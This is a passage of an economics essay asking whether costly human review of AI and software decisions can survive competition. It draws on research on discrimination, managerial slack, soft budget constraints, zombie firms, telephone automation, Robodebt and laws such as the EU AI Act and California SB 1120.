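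In the model, intense competition may lower the standards of non-profits and of suppliers with unusually high ethical standards, and Dewatripont and Tirole think these may need protection. This exception covers much of the costly human control discussed here. An insurer that has people read every claim when its competitors don't could well be such a supplier, but one that keeps an audit team and earns a normal profit probably isn't.

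### How much law did

Discrimination has lasted a long time under competition. In 2004, 47 years after Becker's book, white job applicants in New York still got twice as many positive responses from employers as equally qualified black applicants. Weber and Zulehner describe an Austrian wage gap that had been more or less stable for decades. They suggest that prejudiced founders keep starting new firms because they don't know what their prejudice will cost them. Selection acts on every firm and removes many of these, but others take their place, so discrimination continues.

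Pager credits the decline of discrimination in the United States to changes in employment law and racial attitudes, and leaves open what part competition played. She cites James Heckman and Brook Payner, who studied the textile mills of South Carolina. Black workers' share of the mills' jobs stayed low for about half a century, then rose sharply after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. State law had required the mills to keep black and white workers apart, which made it expensive for an unprejudiced owner to hire from both groups. The long delay may therefore not show that market selection failed, even though textiles was a competitive industry. Austrian law also restricted hiring, barring women from night work and some other jobs until 2002. Law thus helped both to preserve discrimination and to end it, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline competition would have achieved alone.

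### Where the comparison with human control fails

Competition reduces the cost of discrimination. When unprejudiced workshops hire more women, women's wages rise towards men's. Once both earn 100, an employer who hires only men pays nothing extra and can stay in business indefinitely. Competition doesn't remove the cost of human control in the same way. If other insurers dismiss their reviewers, reviewers' wages may fall somewhat, but the price of software doesn't rise to meet them. Software is more likely to become cheaper, which widens the gap. On this point, anyone reasoning from the history of discrimination would overestimate how safe costly human control is.

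An employer may also discriminate without realizing it or knowing what it costs. Reviewers' wages, however, appear in an insurer's accounts every month, so a manager who wants to save that money can find it quickly, without waiting for losses.

Becker's prejudiced employer pays extra wages only to avoid people he dislikes, whereas human reviewers may pay for themselves. Modern law and the market both work against an employer who discriminates, but a law requiring a person to decide each claim would protect human control from the market, as long as it bound every competitor.

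## Market power and managerial slack

Becker argued that a firm can spend up to all of its potential profit on a costly practice and still survive. How much it can spend depends largely on its market power, meaning its ability to keep its price above cost without losing most of its customers.

Suppose only one insurer serves a region. Without human reviewers, each policy costs it 95. It loses 50,000 customers for each 1 it adds to the price, and its most profitable price is 115, at which it sells a million policies and earns 20 million a year. With reviewers, each policy costs 100, the best price rises to 117.50, and the insurer earns 15.3 million on 875,000 policies. It can afford the reviewers indefinitely, but they cost its owners nearly a quarter of their profit, so the owners have a good reason to dismiss them even though no rival threatens the firm. Market power therefore allows a firm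 to keep human control, but whether it does depends on who runs the firm and what they want.

### The quiet life

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He thought monopolists were more likely to settle for less than the maximum profit than to strain to reach it.

In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting loss X-inefficiency. Also called managerial slack, it means costs above the attainable minimum because nobody presses managers or workers to cut them. Leibenstein believed that economists had been studying the wrong loss from monopoly. They had estimated the harm that high prices do by making people buy less, and found it tiny, in one case about a tenth of 1 per cent of national income. Yet firms often cut their costs sharply with the same workers and equipment. In one of his examples, two Egyptian oil refineries stood less than half a mile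 apart, and for years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. The weaker refinery then got new managers and improved greatly with the same workforce.

Morck and Yeung (2010), in *Agency Problems and the Fate of Capitalism*, cite a growing body of evidence that managers often make decisions that don't maximize their firms' value, at considerable cost, although by Friedman's argument such waste should not last. They also describe Michael Jensen's argument that executives like running large companies and invest spare cash in unprofitable projects to make their firms bigger. Slack may therefore not protect human control, because a manager with money to spare might keep the reviewers but might equally well buy an impressive AI system that loses money.

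### Whether human control is waste

George Stigler objected in 1976 that Leibenstein had counted only output, when workers also value rest and agreeable company. If a new manager makes them work faster, output rises but their comfort falls, and an economist who measures only output will mistake this trade-off for a gain in efficiency. Stigler thought economists should not call something waste unless they had a theory of why people make mistakes.

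The 5 per policy that the insurer spends on reviewers is slack if the reviewers catch nothing, the customers don't care, and the managers have never looked at the budget. If the owner would willingly pay 6 to have people decide claims, the money buys something the owner values, and Stigler would see no inefficiency. The accounts look the same in both cases. The difference shows when someone proposes to abolish the reviewers, because nobody will give anything up to keep them if the spending is slack.

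Much human control is probably a mixture. For an insurer with a million policies, a six-person audit team costs 0.6 per policy. An owner who wants people to be able to stop the software, but has no particular wish for them to read every claim, could get what he wants for 0.6. The other 4.4 is then slack, and a more attentive owner with exactly the same values would cut it. (An owner who cares about each customer getting a human decision can't make this substitution.)

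### Why competition might reduce slack

In Oliver Hart's 1983 model, owners run some firms and hired managers run others. The owners of the manager-run firms can't observe how low costs could be, and the managers want to reach a certain profit but gain nothing from exceeding it. Suppose the firms are insurers, the target is a profit of 3 per policy, the price is 103, and better software lowers the attainable cost at every firm from 100 to 95. If the price stays at 103, a hired manager can keep the cost at 100 and still report a profit of 3. But the owner-run insurers use their savings to expand, and the price falls to, say, 99, so the hired manager has to cut the cost to 96 to reach the target.

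This depends on managers being indifferent to extra income. David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that competition can instead increase slack if managers respond strongly enough to pay.

Klaus Schmidt (1997) added the risk of closure, which makes managers work harder to save their firms. But competition can also reduce the gain from cutting costs. An insurer with a million policies saves 5 million a year by dropping its reviewers, but only 2.5 million if rivals take half its customers. If the owners have to pay managers 3 million a year to make and maintain the change, they would do it before the rivals arrive but not afterwards. Schmidt concluded that more competition could, on balance, raise or lower managers' effort, so the question needs evidence.

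### Iron ore mines and Brazilian competition

For almost a century, the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes were the only suppliers to the region's steelmakers. Schmitz (2005) explains in *What Determines Productivity?* that shipping costs kept foreign ore out. As late as 1994, shipping a ton from Brazil cost $24.35 to Chicago but only $6.50 to Europe. In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic. The price of Brazilian ore fell by more than a quarter, and importers began offering it in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota ore.

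Output per hour in Minnesota's mines hardly rose in the 1970s, then more than doubled between 1980 and 1987. Schmitz breaks down the gain much as Dosi and colleagues did for manufacturing. In every year he reports, improvement within mines accounted for at least 73 per cent of the gain, and the closure of weak mines for at most 7 per cent. The technology barely changed, and new investment was unusually low.

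The rules about who could do which jobs changed. Under the old rules, machine operators could not make even simple repairs. The mines had close to 30 classes of repair worker, each confined to its own jobs, so a machine could stand idle while its operator waited for the right person. Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, calculated that it could do without two repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work there fell from over half of all hours to 28 per cent.

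A rule that only an electrician may touch a switch resembles a rule that only a person may approve a claim, so this case is closer to human control than ordinary overstaffing is. It is still a case about labour, because the repair rules gave nobody the power to stop the company's decisions. The speed of the change is a reason for caution. At the selection strength typical of US plants, market selection alone would take decades to displace a practice that raised costs by a third, but the mines abandoned theirs within a few years and most stayed open.

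Local rivalry had not had this effect, because competition puts pressure on a costly practice only if some competitor can do without it. Inland Steel opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, but it had essentially the same union contract and taxes as the existing mines, so it had little chance to undercut them.

Greenwood and Weiss (2013) note in *Mining Surplus* that companies and unions shared the industry's surplus profit before the Brazilians came. Stigler's question applies here too, because idle time may have been part of the workers' share. Schmitz doubts that this explains much, because the rules left machines idle as well as men. Furnaces kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit while the rest of a mine waited for a repair, which did the workers no good. He suggests that the groups may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings, or to trust each other to keep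 to a deal. This fits Nelson and Winter's description of a routine as a truce, and it means that a practice can be pure waste and still be hard to remove.

### Concrete plants with many neighbours or few

The iron ore evidence comes from one extreme shock, but ready-mixed concrete allows many milder comparisons. Concrete has to reach the building site quickly, so plants compete only with their neighbours and each area is its own market. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, found that US markets with denser demand, and therefore more plants close together, had higher average and minimum productivity and less spread between plants.

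His explanation is selection. Where customers can easily switch, high-cost plants can't cover their costs. Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, sets out a model of this and finds the same pattern across US manufacturing industries. Each firm sells (P − p)/γ, where p is its price and P is the price at which it would lose its last customer. A high γ means that few customers leave when the price goes up. Founders pay an entry cost s before they learn what their own costs will be. In the simple case where possible costs are spread evenly over a range of width w, starting at a, and there are no fixed running costs, the model implies that the highest cost with which a firm can survive is

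c* = a + (12 × γ × s × w)^(1/3)

Suppose the best possible insurer has a cost of 90 and c* is 96. The insurer without reviewers survives at 95, and the one with reviewers fails at 100. Doubling γ would raise c* only to about 97.6. Both insurers would survive if c* reached 102, but γ would have to be eight times as high, so that a price rise drove away only an eighth as many customers. Customer loyalty gives high-cost firms limited protection because the profits it brings also attract new firms.

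In the model no firm can change its costs, so competition can raise productivity only through selection. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, returned to the American concrete industry to test this explanation against the alternative that competition makes the same plants more productive, for example by reducing slack. Backus found no sign of stronger selection in the more competitive markets and concluded that productivity responds to competition directly.

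Evidence from Japan is consistent with this. Japan lets concrete producers form local cartels, which fix prices and share out orders, and these cartels sometimes break down. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) follows plants in 34 markets on Hokkaido. After a cartel collapsed, its plants' productivity rose by 14.3 to 19 per cent on average. The least productive plants improved most, as did plants with many neighbours, and both groups cut jobs. Hardly any of the gain came from plants leaving the market or from customers moving to more productive plants.

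When a cartel formed, however, productivity did not fall significantly. Imahie and colleagues suggest that plants become slack only gradually because their managers can't be sure the cartel will last. If human control behaves like slack, an industry that is already concentrated when capable software arrives may keep its reviewers for years, while one that goes through a price war first and consolidates later may lose them and not bring them back.

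### Managers who need not fear a takeover

Slack can also end without competition for customers. Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine, faced no threat from rivals in 1986, when new owners replaced its senior managers and abruptly abolished its work rules. The union and the regional government resisted for some months. Schmitz reports that over the next five years the mine's output rose by about 75 per cent and its output per worker tripled.

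If the threat of takeover keeps managers alert, laws that discourage takeovers should let them relax. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed laws that made a hostile buyer wait several years before merging with its target. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) compared plants whose parent companies came under these laws with plants whose parents did not. At the affected companies, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff. These companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Their managers seem to have preferred Hicks's quiet life to the empire-building that Jensen's argument would predict.

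Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) then divided companies by how competitive their industries were. Profitability dropped only in the less competitive industries, where wages, overheads and the cost of other inputs all went up. The laws made no significant difference in competitive industries. So a manager who wants to keep an expensive practice apparently needs protection from both competition and takeovers.

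Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that these laws should have changed little because boards could already block hostile buyers by other means. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry found in 2018 that several published results depend on how researchers treat earlier laws and court rulings. The contrast between competitive and uncompetitive industries is plausible, but the evidence for it relies on laws that may have had little effect.

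None of these studies measured human control. The cost of reviewers would appear in higher white-collar wages and overheads, but so would the cost of a larger head office.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

A firm may be slow to replace people for reasons other than comfort. AT&T dominated the US telephone business for a century, and operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of its workforce. Almon Strowger invented a switch that could do their work in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in 1919, had converted 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

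Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, think AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators mainly because so much else had to change too, although the delay looks like a monopolist enjoying a quiet life. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote out the bills and helped people who had the wrong number. Dialling required new telephones, directories and accounting, and a public willing to do the work itself. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T printed letters next to the numbers.

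Their model shows why such a firm might change nothing for years and then change everything. A central task, here connecting calls, enters into each of the firm's other activities. Automating both the central task and an activity saves a, half from each, and the firm saves a further b when the two use the same method. The activity then costs

- 1 − b if both are manual,
- 1 − a/2 if only the central task is automatic,
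- 1 − a − b if both are automatic.

With a at 0.10 and b at 0.08, these costs are 0.92, 0.95 and 0.82. An insurer could be in this position if its appeals, letters and dealings with garages are all designed for claims decided by a person. Handing only the approvals to software would raise its costs, and it would save money only after rebuilding the rest, much as Alchian's grasshopper has to go down before it can go up. An insurer with a hundred rivals would face the same problem, so a delay of this kind is not evidence of market power. A new insurer avoids the problem because it has nothing to rebuild.

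The size of local markets explains much of the remaining delay. Manual exchanges struggled as the number of possible connections grew. Among Q subscribers that number is Q(Q − 1)/2, which passes a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. Automation therefore saved far more in cities. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had introduced dialling in 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 7 per cent of those outside the top 500.

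It is hard to say how much weak competition added to AT&T's delay in automating its telephone exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross report that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. The slow pace therefore can't be explained by something peculiar to American regulation, but both countries had state-owned telephone services, so the comparison can't rule out monopoly as a cause. A handful of small independent companies were using Strowger's automatic switch well before AT&T, which fits the weak-competition explanation. Against it, AT&T's own early trials found no real saving, and regulators tied its profits to its capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines.

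Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* describes AT&T's conversion of over half the US telephone network to mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940 as one of the largest automation investments in modern history. To keep growing at the same rate without automating, AT&T would soon have needed most of the young women in American cities as operators. It was a near-monopolist, so it removed people from the work on a huge scale with few competitors to force it. But the operators had no say in AT&T's decisions, and the managers kept theirs throughout, so the case is evidence about labour and the pace of change, not about human control.

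### The dispute over rising markups

How many firms could afford costly control depends on how common market power is, and economists disagree about that. They usually measure market power by the markup, the percentage by which price exceeds marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated that the average markup of listed US companies rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Most of the increase came from a minority of firms with very high markups, while the median firm's markup hardly changed.

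James Traina replied that most of the rise in markups disappears if one counts marketing and management among the costs that vary with output. Steve Bond and colleagues argued in 2021 that the method can't recover markups from revenue data without data on quantities. Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems, but their results differ, perhaps because the industries themselves differ. Hendrik Döpper and colleagues found that markups on US consumer products rose by about 30 per cent between 2006 and 2019. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu (2024) found that car makers' markups fell substantially between 1980 and 2018.

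Even an undisputed markup doesn't measure what a firm can spend on human control, because it leaves out every cost except marginal cost. An insurer that charges 103 for a policy with a marginal cost of 64 has a markup of 61 per cent. If its offices, software and advertising come to another 36 per policy, it earns 3, and a control cost of 5 would put it out of business. Döpper and colleagues' explanation of why markups rose is more informative than the size of the rise. They found that markups rose mainly because costs fell while prices stayed about the same. If AI also lowers costs without lowering prices, firms will have more money to spend on human control, at least until a competitor cuts prices.

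### Anthropic's founders and the delayed training run

The managers in these studies had to worry about shareholders, but founders with enough votes to control their companies do not. Owners with such control are common. Cheffins (2002), in *Corporate Law and Ownership Structure*, cites a study of almost 700 companies in 27 rich countries, in which most of the companies had a dominant owner, such as a family or the state.

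Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a current example. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A trust whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on nearly all other matters. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which will not reduce their votes.

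Five weeks later the chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. This is human control in the sense used here, because people in the firm had the authority to hold back a profitable activity and did so. The delay is also expensive because rivals release new models every few months.

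The voting structure protects founders who make such a decision, and the pledge reduces their financial loss. If a delay lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, a founder with a stake worth 100 loses 1 if they keep the whole stake, but 0.2 if they give away 80 per cent of it. The same is true for a founder who rushes or makes a serious mistake, since outside shareholders couldn't stop that either. One delay, announced so soon after the filing, doesn't show what the founders would do after several years of complaints from public investors.

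*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can pay for more delays of this kind as long as it has revenue or investors to fund them. Its founders' votes don't stop customers from moving to OpenAI or Google, and if many left, the company would have less to spend on restraint.

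## Soft budget constraints and sectors where profit does not decide survival

Becker allowed for firms that stay open because someone else covers their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied an economy where this was normal. From 1968 Hungary's government told state-owned firms to pursue profit and tied managers' bonuses to it, yet firms that made losses hardly ever closed. In work published in 1979 and 1980, Kornai attributed this to what he called the soft budget constraint, an organization's expectation that someone will cover its losses.

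*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) lists subsidies, tax exemptions and soft credit among the forms that support can take. If the insurer with reviewers loses 3 on every policy at a price of 97, the state could pay it 3 per policy, excuse it from a tax of the same amount, or lend it money that nobody expects it to repay. A regulator that sets premiums could also approve a price of 100, so that customers cover the loss. Only the direct payment would look like a subsidy in the accounts.

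Kornai measured softness by how likely managers think a rescue is, so a budget can be soft before anyone pays for a rescue. Suppose the insurer's reserves will last four years and dismissing the reviewers would save the firm. The manager counts the quarrel that dismissing them would cause as a loss of 4, and the firm's closure as a loss of 10. A manager who expects no rescue dismisses the reviewers, but one who thinks a rescue is more than 60 per cent likely keeps them, because the expected loss from closure is then below 4. The reviewers keep their jobs as long as the manager believes this, even if no rescue ever comes. In a later study, also called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) points out that a single bailout does not create such a belief by itself.

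The same expectation of a bailout can also lead firms to drop human control. Suppose control costs a firm 2 a year and saves it an average of 3 a year by preventing disasters. If the owners think there is a 50% chance that the government would cover their loss, control saves them only 1.5, and they do better without it. A soft budget constraint therefore protects human control that loses money, but weakens owners' financial reason to keep control that prevents disasters.

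### Why lenders refinance projects they would have refused

Kornai attributed the rescues to paternalism, the state's reluctance to let its own firms fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* disputes that this is the main cause. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) show in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that a lender who cares only about money may also rescue a bad borrower.

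In their model, a good project costs 1 and finishes in one period. A poor project costs 1 in each of two periods and returns nothing until the end. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first 1. If the project is poor, the bank can then stop lending, or lend another 1 and supervise the project closely.

Suppose a finished poor project is worth 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Supervision that gives it an 80 per cent chance of success costs the bank 1.6. The project is then worth 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 to the bank on average, which is more than the 1 it still has to lend. But it is less than the 2 that the whole project costs, so the bank would have refused at the start had it known the project was poor.

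| Outcome | Bank's gain | Entrepreneur's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Poor project, stopped after one period | −1 | −0.1 |
| Poor project, refinanced | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The bank prefers losing 0.4 to losing 1, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can foresee this, and they apply because they expect to gain 0.2. A threat to cut them off would keep them away if they believed it, but they don't. If four applicants in five have good projects, the bank still makes an average of 0.16 on each applicant and keeps lending to all of them.

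Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among lenders. Suppose the first bank has only 1 to lend, so a second bank would have to lend the other 1, and the second bank can't see how well the first has supervised the project. If the second bank expects an 80 per cent chance of success, it will ask for 1.25 of the 4 that a successful project pays, to get its 1 back on average. But the first bank then keeps only 2.75, so it supervises less, and the chance falls to 55 per cent (assuming the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of success). The second bank foresees this and asks for 1.82, which weakens supervision further. After a few more rounds of this reasoning, it would have to ask for more than 4, so it doesn't lend. Entrepreneurs with poor projects then have no reason to apply.

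Dispersed lenders also turn away good projects that pay off slowly. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may be why American and British firms seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks. An audit team that needs three years to learn where claims software goes wrong is one such slow investment, and an insurer backed by one patient bank could find the team easier to finance.

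The bank in this model rescues a firm to recover its money and has no reason to preserve the way the firm works. If the insurer could save 5 million a year by dismissing its reviewers, much of that would go towards repaying the loan, so the bank might make the dismissals a condition of lending again. Governments that rescue firms to save jobs are more likely to protect the reviewers' employment, though not necessarily their power to overrule the software.

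### Firms that lenders keep alive

Japan is the best-known case. Share prices fell by about 60 per cent in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land later lost about half its value. Many borrowers could no longer repay. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explain why banks kept lending to them. A bank usually had to set aside 70 per cent of a loan it classed as at risk, but at most 15 per cent if it first restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest. Restructuring therefore let a bank disguise a bad loan and set aside much less money.

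Caballero and colleagues called the borrowers zombies. To identify them, they calculated the least interest an excellent borrower could have paid and looked for firms that paid less. By the early 2000s about 30 per cent of the listed firms they studied, with about 15 per cent of the assets, were receiving such help. Selection may even have favoured less productive firms. Studies of the period cited by Caballero and colleagues found that, in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived.

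A broader measure counts a firm as a zombie if it is at least ten years old and has earned too little to pay its interest for three years in a row. Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot (2018), in *The Walking Dead*, applied it to 2013 data from 13 countries. Zombies held 19 per cent of the capital in Italy, about 7.5 per cent in Britain and under 5 per cent in Slovenia. In Italy they were 6 per cent of firms but had 10 per cent of the employees. Across the 13 countries, firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to be zombies as firms with fewer than 20, perhaps because governments and banks are more reluctant to let large employers fail.

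The most recent estimates, in *Zombie Firms and Productivity* (Andler, 2026), are based on French tax records for 2009 to 2023. Zombies made up 3.7 per cent of mature French-owned firms and employed 8 per cent of those firms' workers. Their share of employment rose to 9 per cent in 2022, after the government's pandemic support, and returned to 8 per cent in 2023. A zombie had an 81 per cent chance of still being one the next year. If that chance stays the same however long a firm has been in trouble, about a third of zombies are still zombies after five years and about an eighth after ten, while the others recover or close. The insurer with reviewers could therefore last longer on outside help than on its own reserves, but probably not for decades.

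The measure picks out firms with heavy debts, whatever the reason for them. An efficient insurer that borrowed to buy a rival could count as a zombie, while a very wasteful one with no debts would not. Multinationals can also look like zombies because they report their profits in other countries. When Andler corrected for this, zombies' share of employment at French multinationals fell from 14 to 10 per cent on average.

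None of these studies recorded whether people controlled the firms' decisions. Lenders may equally keep an insurer in business after its unsupervised software has mistakenly paid out large sums.

### What rescued firms do to their rivals

When a failing firm stays open, it keeps selling and keeps its staff, which holds prices down and wages up for other firms. Suppose an automated insurer should have closed after its software made ruinous errors, but its bank keeps funding it. A policy sells for 98 with that insurer in the market and would sell for 101 without it. A careful competitor that employs human reviewers and spends 100 per policy therefore loses 2 on each one instead of earning 1, so rescuing one firm can eliminate human control at another.

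Caballero and colleagues found that healthy Japanese firms invested less and hired fewer people where zombies were common. They estimate that the rise in zombies lowered investment by 4 to 36 per cent a year, depending on the industry. Adalet McGowan and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect across nine countries, where the typical healthy firm would have invested 2 per cent more in 2013 if zombies' share of capital had stayed at its 2007 level. Young firms' hiring was especially sensitive to zombies.

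These estimates compare healthy firms with zombies in the same industry, and Adalet McGowan and colleagues warn that they are correlations. The comparison also misses anything that helps both groups, such as spending by workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini studied Italian firms and their banks, and their results suggested that such benefits offset some of the harm, at least in the short run. In France, Andler found little sign that zombies slowed the growth of healthy firms. Fewer weak firms closed in industries with many zombies, and fewer new firms seemed to start, although the evidence for the latter was inconclusive.

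Governments can reduce this kind of shelter by reforming bankruptcy law. In data from the world's 20 largest economies between 1990 and 2021, substantial reforms shortened the time zombie firms stayed in the market by 25 per cent, according to Queen's University's Smith School of Business.

### Hospitals compete for patients

A public hospital that runs out of money seldom closes. Kornai later applied his idea of the soft budget constraint to hospitals and explained why everyone involved tends to overspend. Patients want the best treatment and doctors want to give it, while directors and politicians do not want to be the ones to refuse. Each level passes its debts up to the next. On this account, a hospital could pay doctors to check every recommendation its software makes and pass the expense on to the ministry.

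*Health Care Exceptionalism?* (2016), by Amitabh Chandra, Amy Finkelstein, Adam Sacarny and Chad Syverson, found that better US hospitals had larger market shares and went on to grow faster, even though pressure from profit is weak. The study used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, on patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia and patients who had hip or knee replacements. It measured hospital quality by results such as survival, adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. The link between quality and market share was stronger among patients with more scope to choose their hospital, which suggests that it came from the choices of patients or the doctors who advise them. Practice may also make large hospitals better, but that would not easily explain why hospitals that were already better then grew more.

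This kind of selection affects costly human control differently from selection in the insurance example. Medicare sets the rates it pays, so a hospital can't attract Medicare patients by being cheaper. If having doctors check the software saves lives, the hospital gains patients even if the checking costs more than it brings in. If the checking makes no difference to patients' survival, patients will not leave because of its cost, and the only pressure to stop it comes from the hospital's own budget. If doctors make results worse by overruling the software, patients will drift to hospitals where doctors can't overrule it. The study measured the quality of care, not who made the decisions, so it supports human control only as far as human control improves care.

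### What takes the place of profit

When parents can choose a school and public money follows the pupil, schools resemble hospitals. A school that receives 10,000 per pupil and loses 50 pupils has 500,000 less to spend. Parents can compare exam results more easily than they can find out whether a teacher or a computer program decided to exclude a child, so their choices put little pressure on schools to use one rather than the other.

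Charities depend on donors, who rarely see the results of what they pay for. Many donors judge a charity by how little it spends on administration, which includes paying people to review applications for help. This puts pressure on charities to cut human control, even where the reviewers direct money to better uses.

Professional norms mostly favour human control. Doctors, teachers and judges learn that certain decisions are theirs to make, and colleagues think badly of anyone who signs whatever the software proposes. Such norms can last a long time even when giving up human control would save money, because no manager can abolish them. They may weaken as people who trained alongside the software take over. They also do more to protect professionals' authority to decide than the time they need to exercise it.

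A public agency often has no competitor. The term for shifts in market share in the formula for H, the fraction of decisions under human control, is then zero, so H changes only if the agency changes what it does. This can make human control last, since an agency that saves 5 million by dismissing reviewers may get 5 million less the next year, which leaves its managers little reason to dismiss them. Human control can also end abruptly. When one agency decides every benefit claim in a country, a single decision can take H from 100 per cent to almost nothing, whereas an industry of insurers would change firm by firm.

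Voters can reverse such a decision, sometimes quickly. In 2020 the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams in England, and the exam regulator used a formula to adjust the grades teachers proposed, lowering nearly 40 per cent of them. After four days of protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades. Hundreds of thousands of families had received their results on the same morning and could see at once what the formula had done.

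### Budget pressure without a rival

Australia's welfare agency took much longer to change course. Its Robodebt scheme compared people's benefits with their yearly income from tax records and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. A student who earned 13,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half appeared to have earned 500 in all 26 fortnights, including those when the student had rightly claimed full benefits. Staff had previously looked into such mismatches, but from 2016 the software sent out demands largely without their checks, and recipients had to prove the demands wrong. The government was counting on the money for its budget. It did not stop relying on the averages until late 2019, during a court case, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

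No competitor forced the agency to do this. People lost control of the decisions because the government wanted to save money and benefit claimants bore the consequences of the mistakes. The students in England had far more public sympathy, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

Budget pressure can also erode human control without anyone deciding to end it. If an agency's caseload grows by 4 per cent a year and its staff does not grow, it has 48 per cent more cases after ten years. Reviewers who once had 20 minutes for each case then have 13 and a half, even though a person still signs every case and the agency's accounts show no cut.

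### How much of the economy this covers

Governments employ about 18 per cent of workers in the average OECD country, from about 5 per cent in Japan to about 30 per cent in Norway. In the United States, governments provide about 15 per cent of jobs outside farming, and non-profit organizations provide a tenth of private-sector jobs, mostly in health care and education. Nearly a quarter of US employment is therefore in organizations that have no owners to collect a profit.

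The share of output is harder to measure, because statisticians value many public services at their cost. An agency that replaced its reviewers with cheaper software could appear to produce less, even if it settled the same claims just as well.

Government provides about a fifth of French jobs, and zombie firms, which survive on outside support, add to that. If their 8 per cent share of employment held across the whole private sector, they would provide about 6 per cent of all jobs. That share is probably too high, because young firms don't count as zombies. On these figures, roughly a quarter of French employment would be in organizations that can survive for years without covering their costs. A minister or hospital director could still hand the decisions of most of these workers to software next year, and many such officials are under pressure to save money.

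## Laws and contracts that require a human decision

If the law requires a person to make a decision, a hospital or an insurer can't hand it to software, and neither can its competitors. Market power or a subsidy protects human control by letting a firm survive with higher costs than its competitors, whereas a legal mandate protects it by preventing competitors from gaining a cost advantage through automation.

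Suppose a new law requires a person to approve every household claim. The insurer without reviewers must hire some, which raises its cost from 95 to 100 per policy. If investors need a profit of 3 per policy, competition would have pushed the price down to 98 without the law, but now the price can't stay below 103. Customers pay 5 more, and neither insurer loses business because of its reviewers. Selection still acts on the insurers' other differences.

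This fails if customers can switch to something the law doesn't cover. Suppose a foreign insurer, exempt from the law, sells the same policy for 98, and each year a tenth of the remaining domestic customers move to it. After ten years the domestic insurers all still have reviewers, and none has gained on the others, but together they have only 35 per cent of the market, so people control only that share of its decisions. How fast customers leave depends on the price gap and on how easily they can switch. Few would move to save the 0.6 per policy that an audit team costs, for example.

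### Two laws about authority

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to protecting human control itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Another article requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

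The EU AI Act requires that people have the authority to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't protect any particular job. Nor does it generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this rule for policing and border control. The Act counts the use of AI to price health insurance as high-risk, but an insurer that does this could probably comply with something like the six-person audit team. The Act also covers foreign firms if people in the EU use their systems' output, so customers there have few exempt firms to switch to. But it doesn't treat the handling of household claims as high-risk, so its human oversight requirement, Article 14, wouldn't apply to the two insurers in the example.

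The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement doesn't bind anyone yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Firms that dismiss their reviewers before then may have to rebuild skills they have lost.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may do so, and must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. When an insurer refuses care, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the decision.

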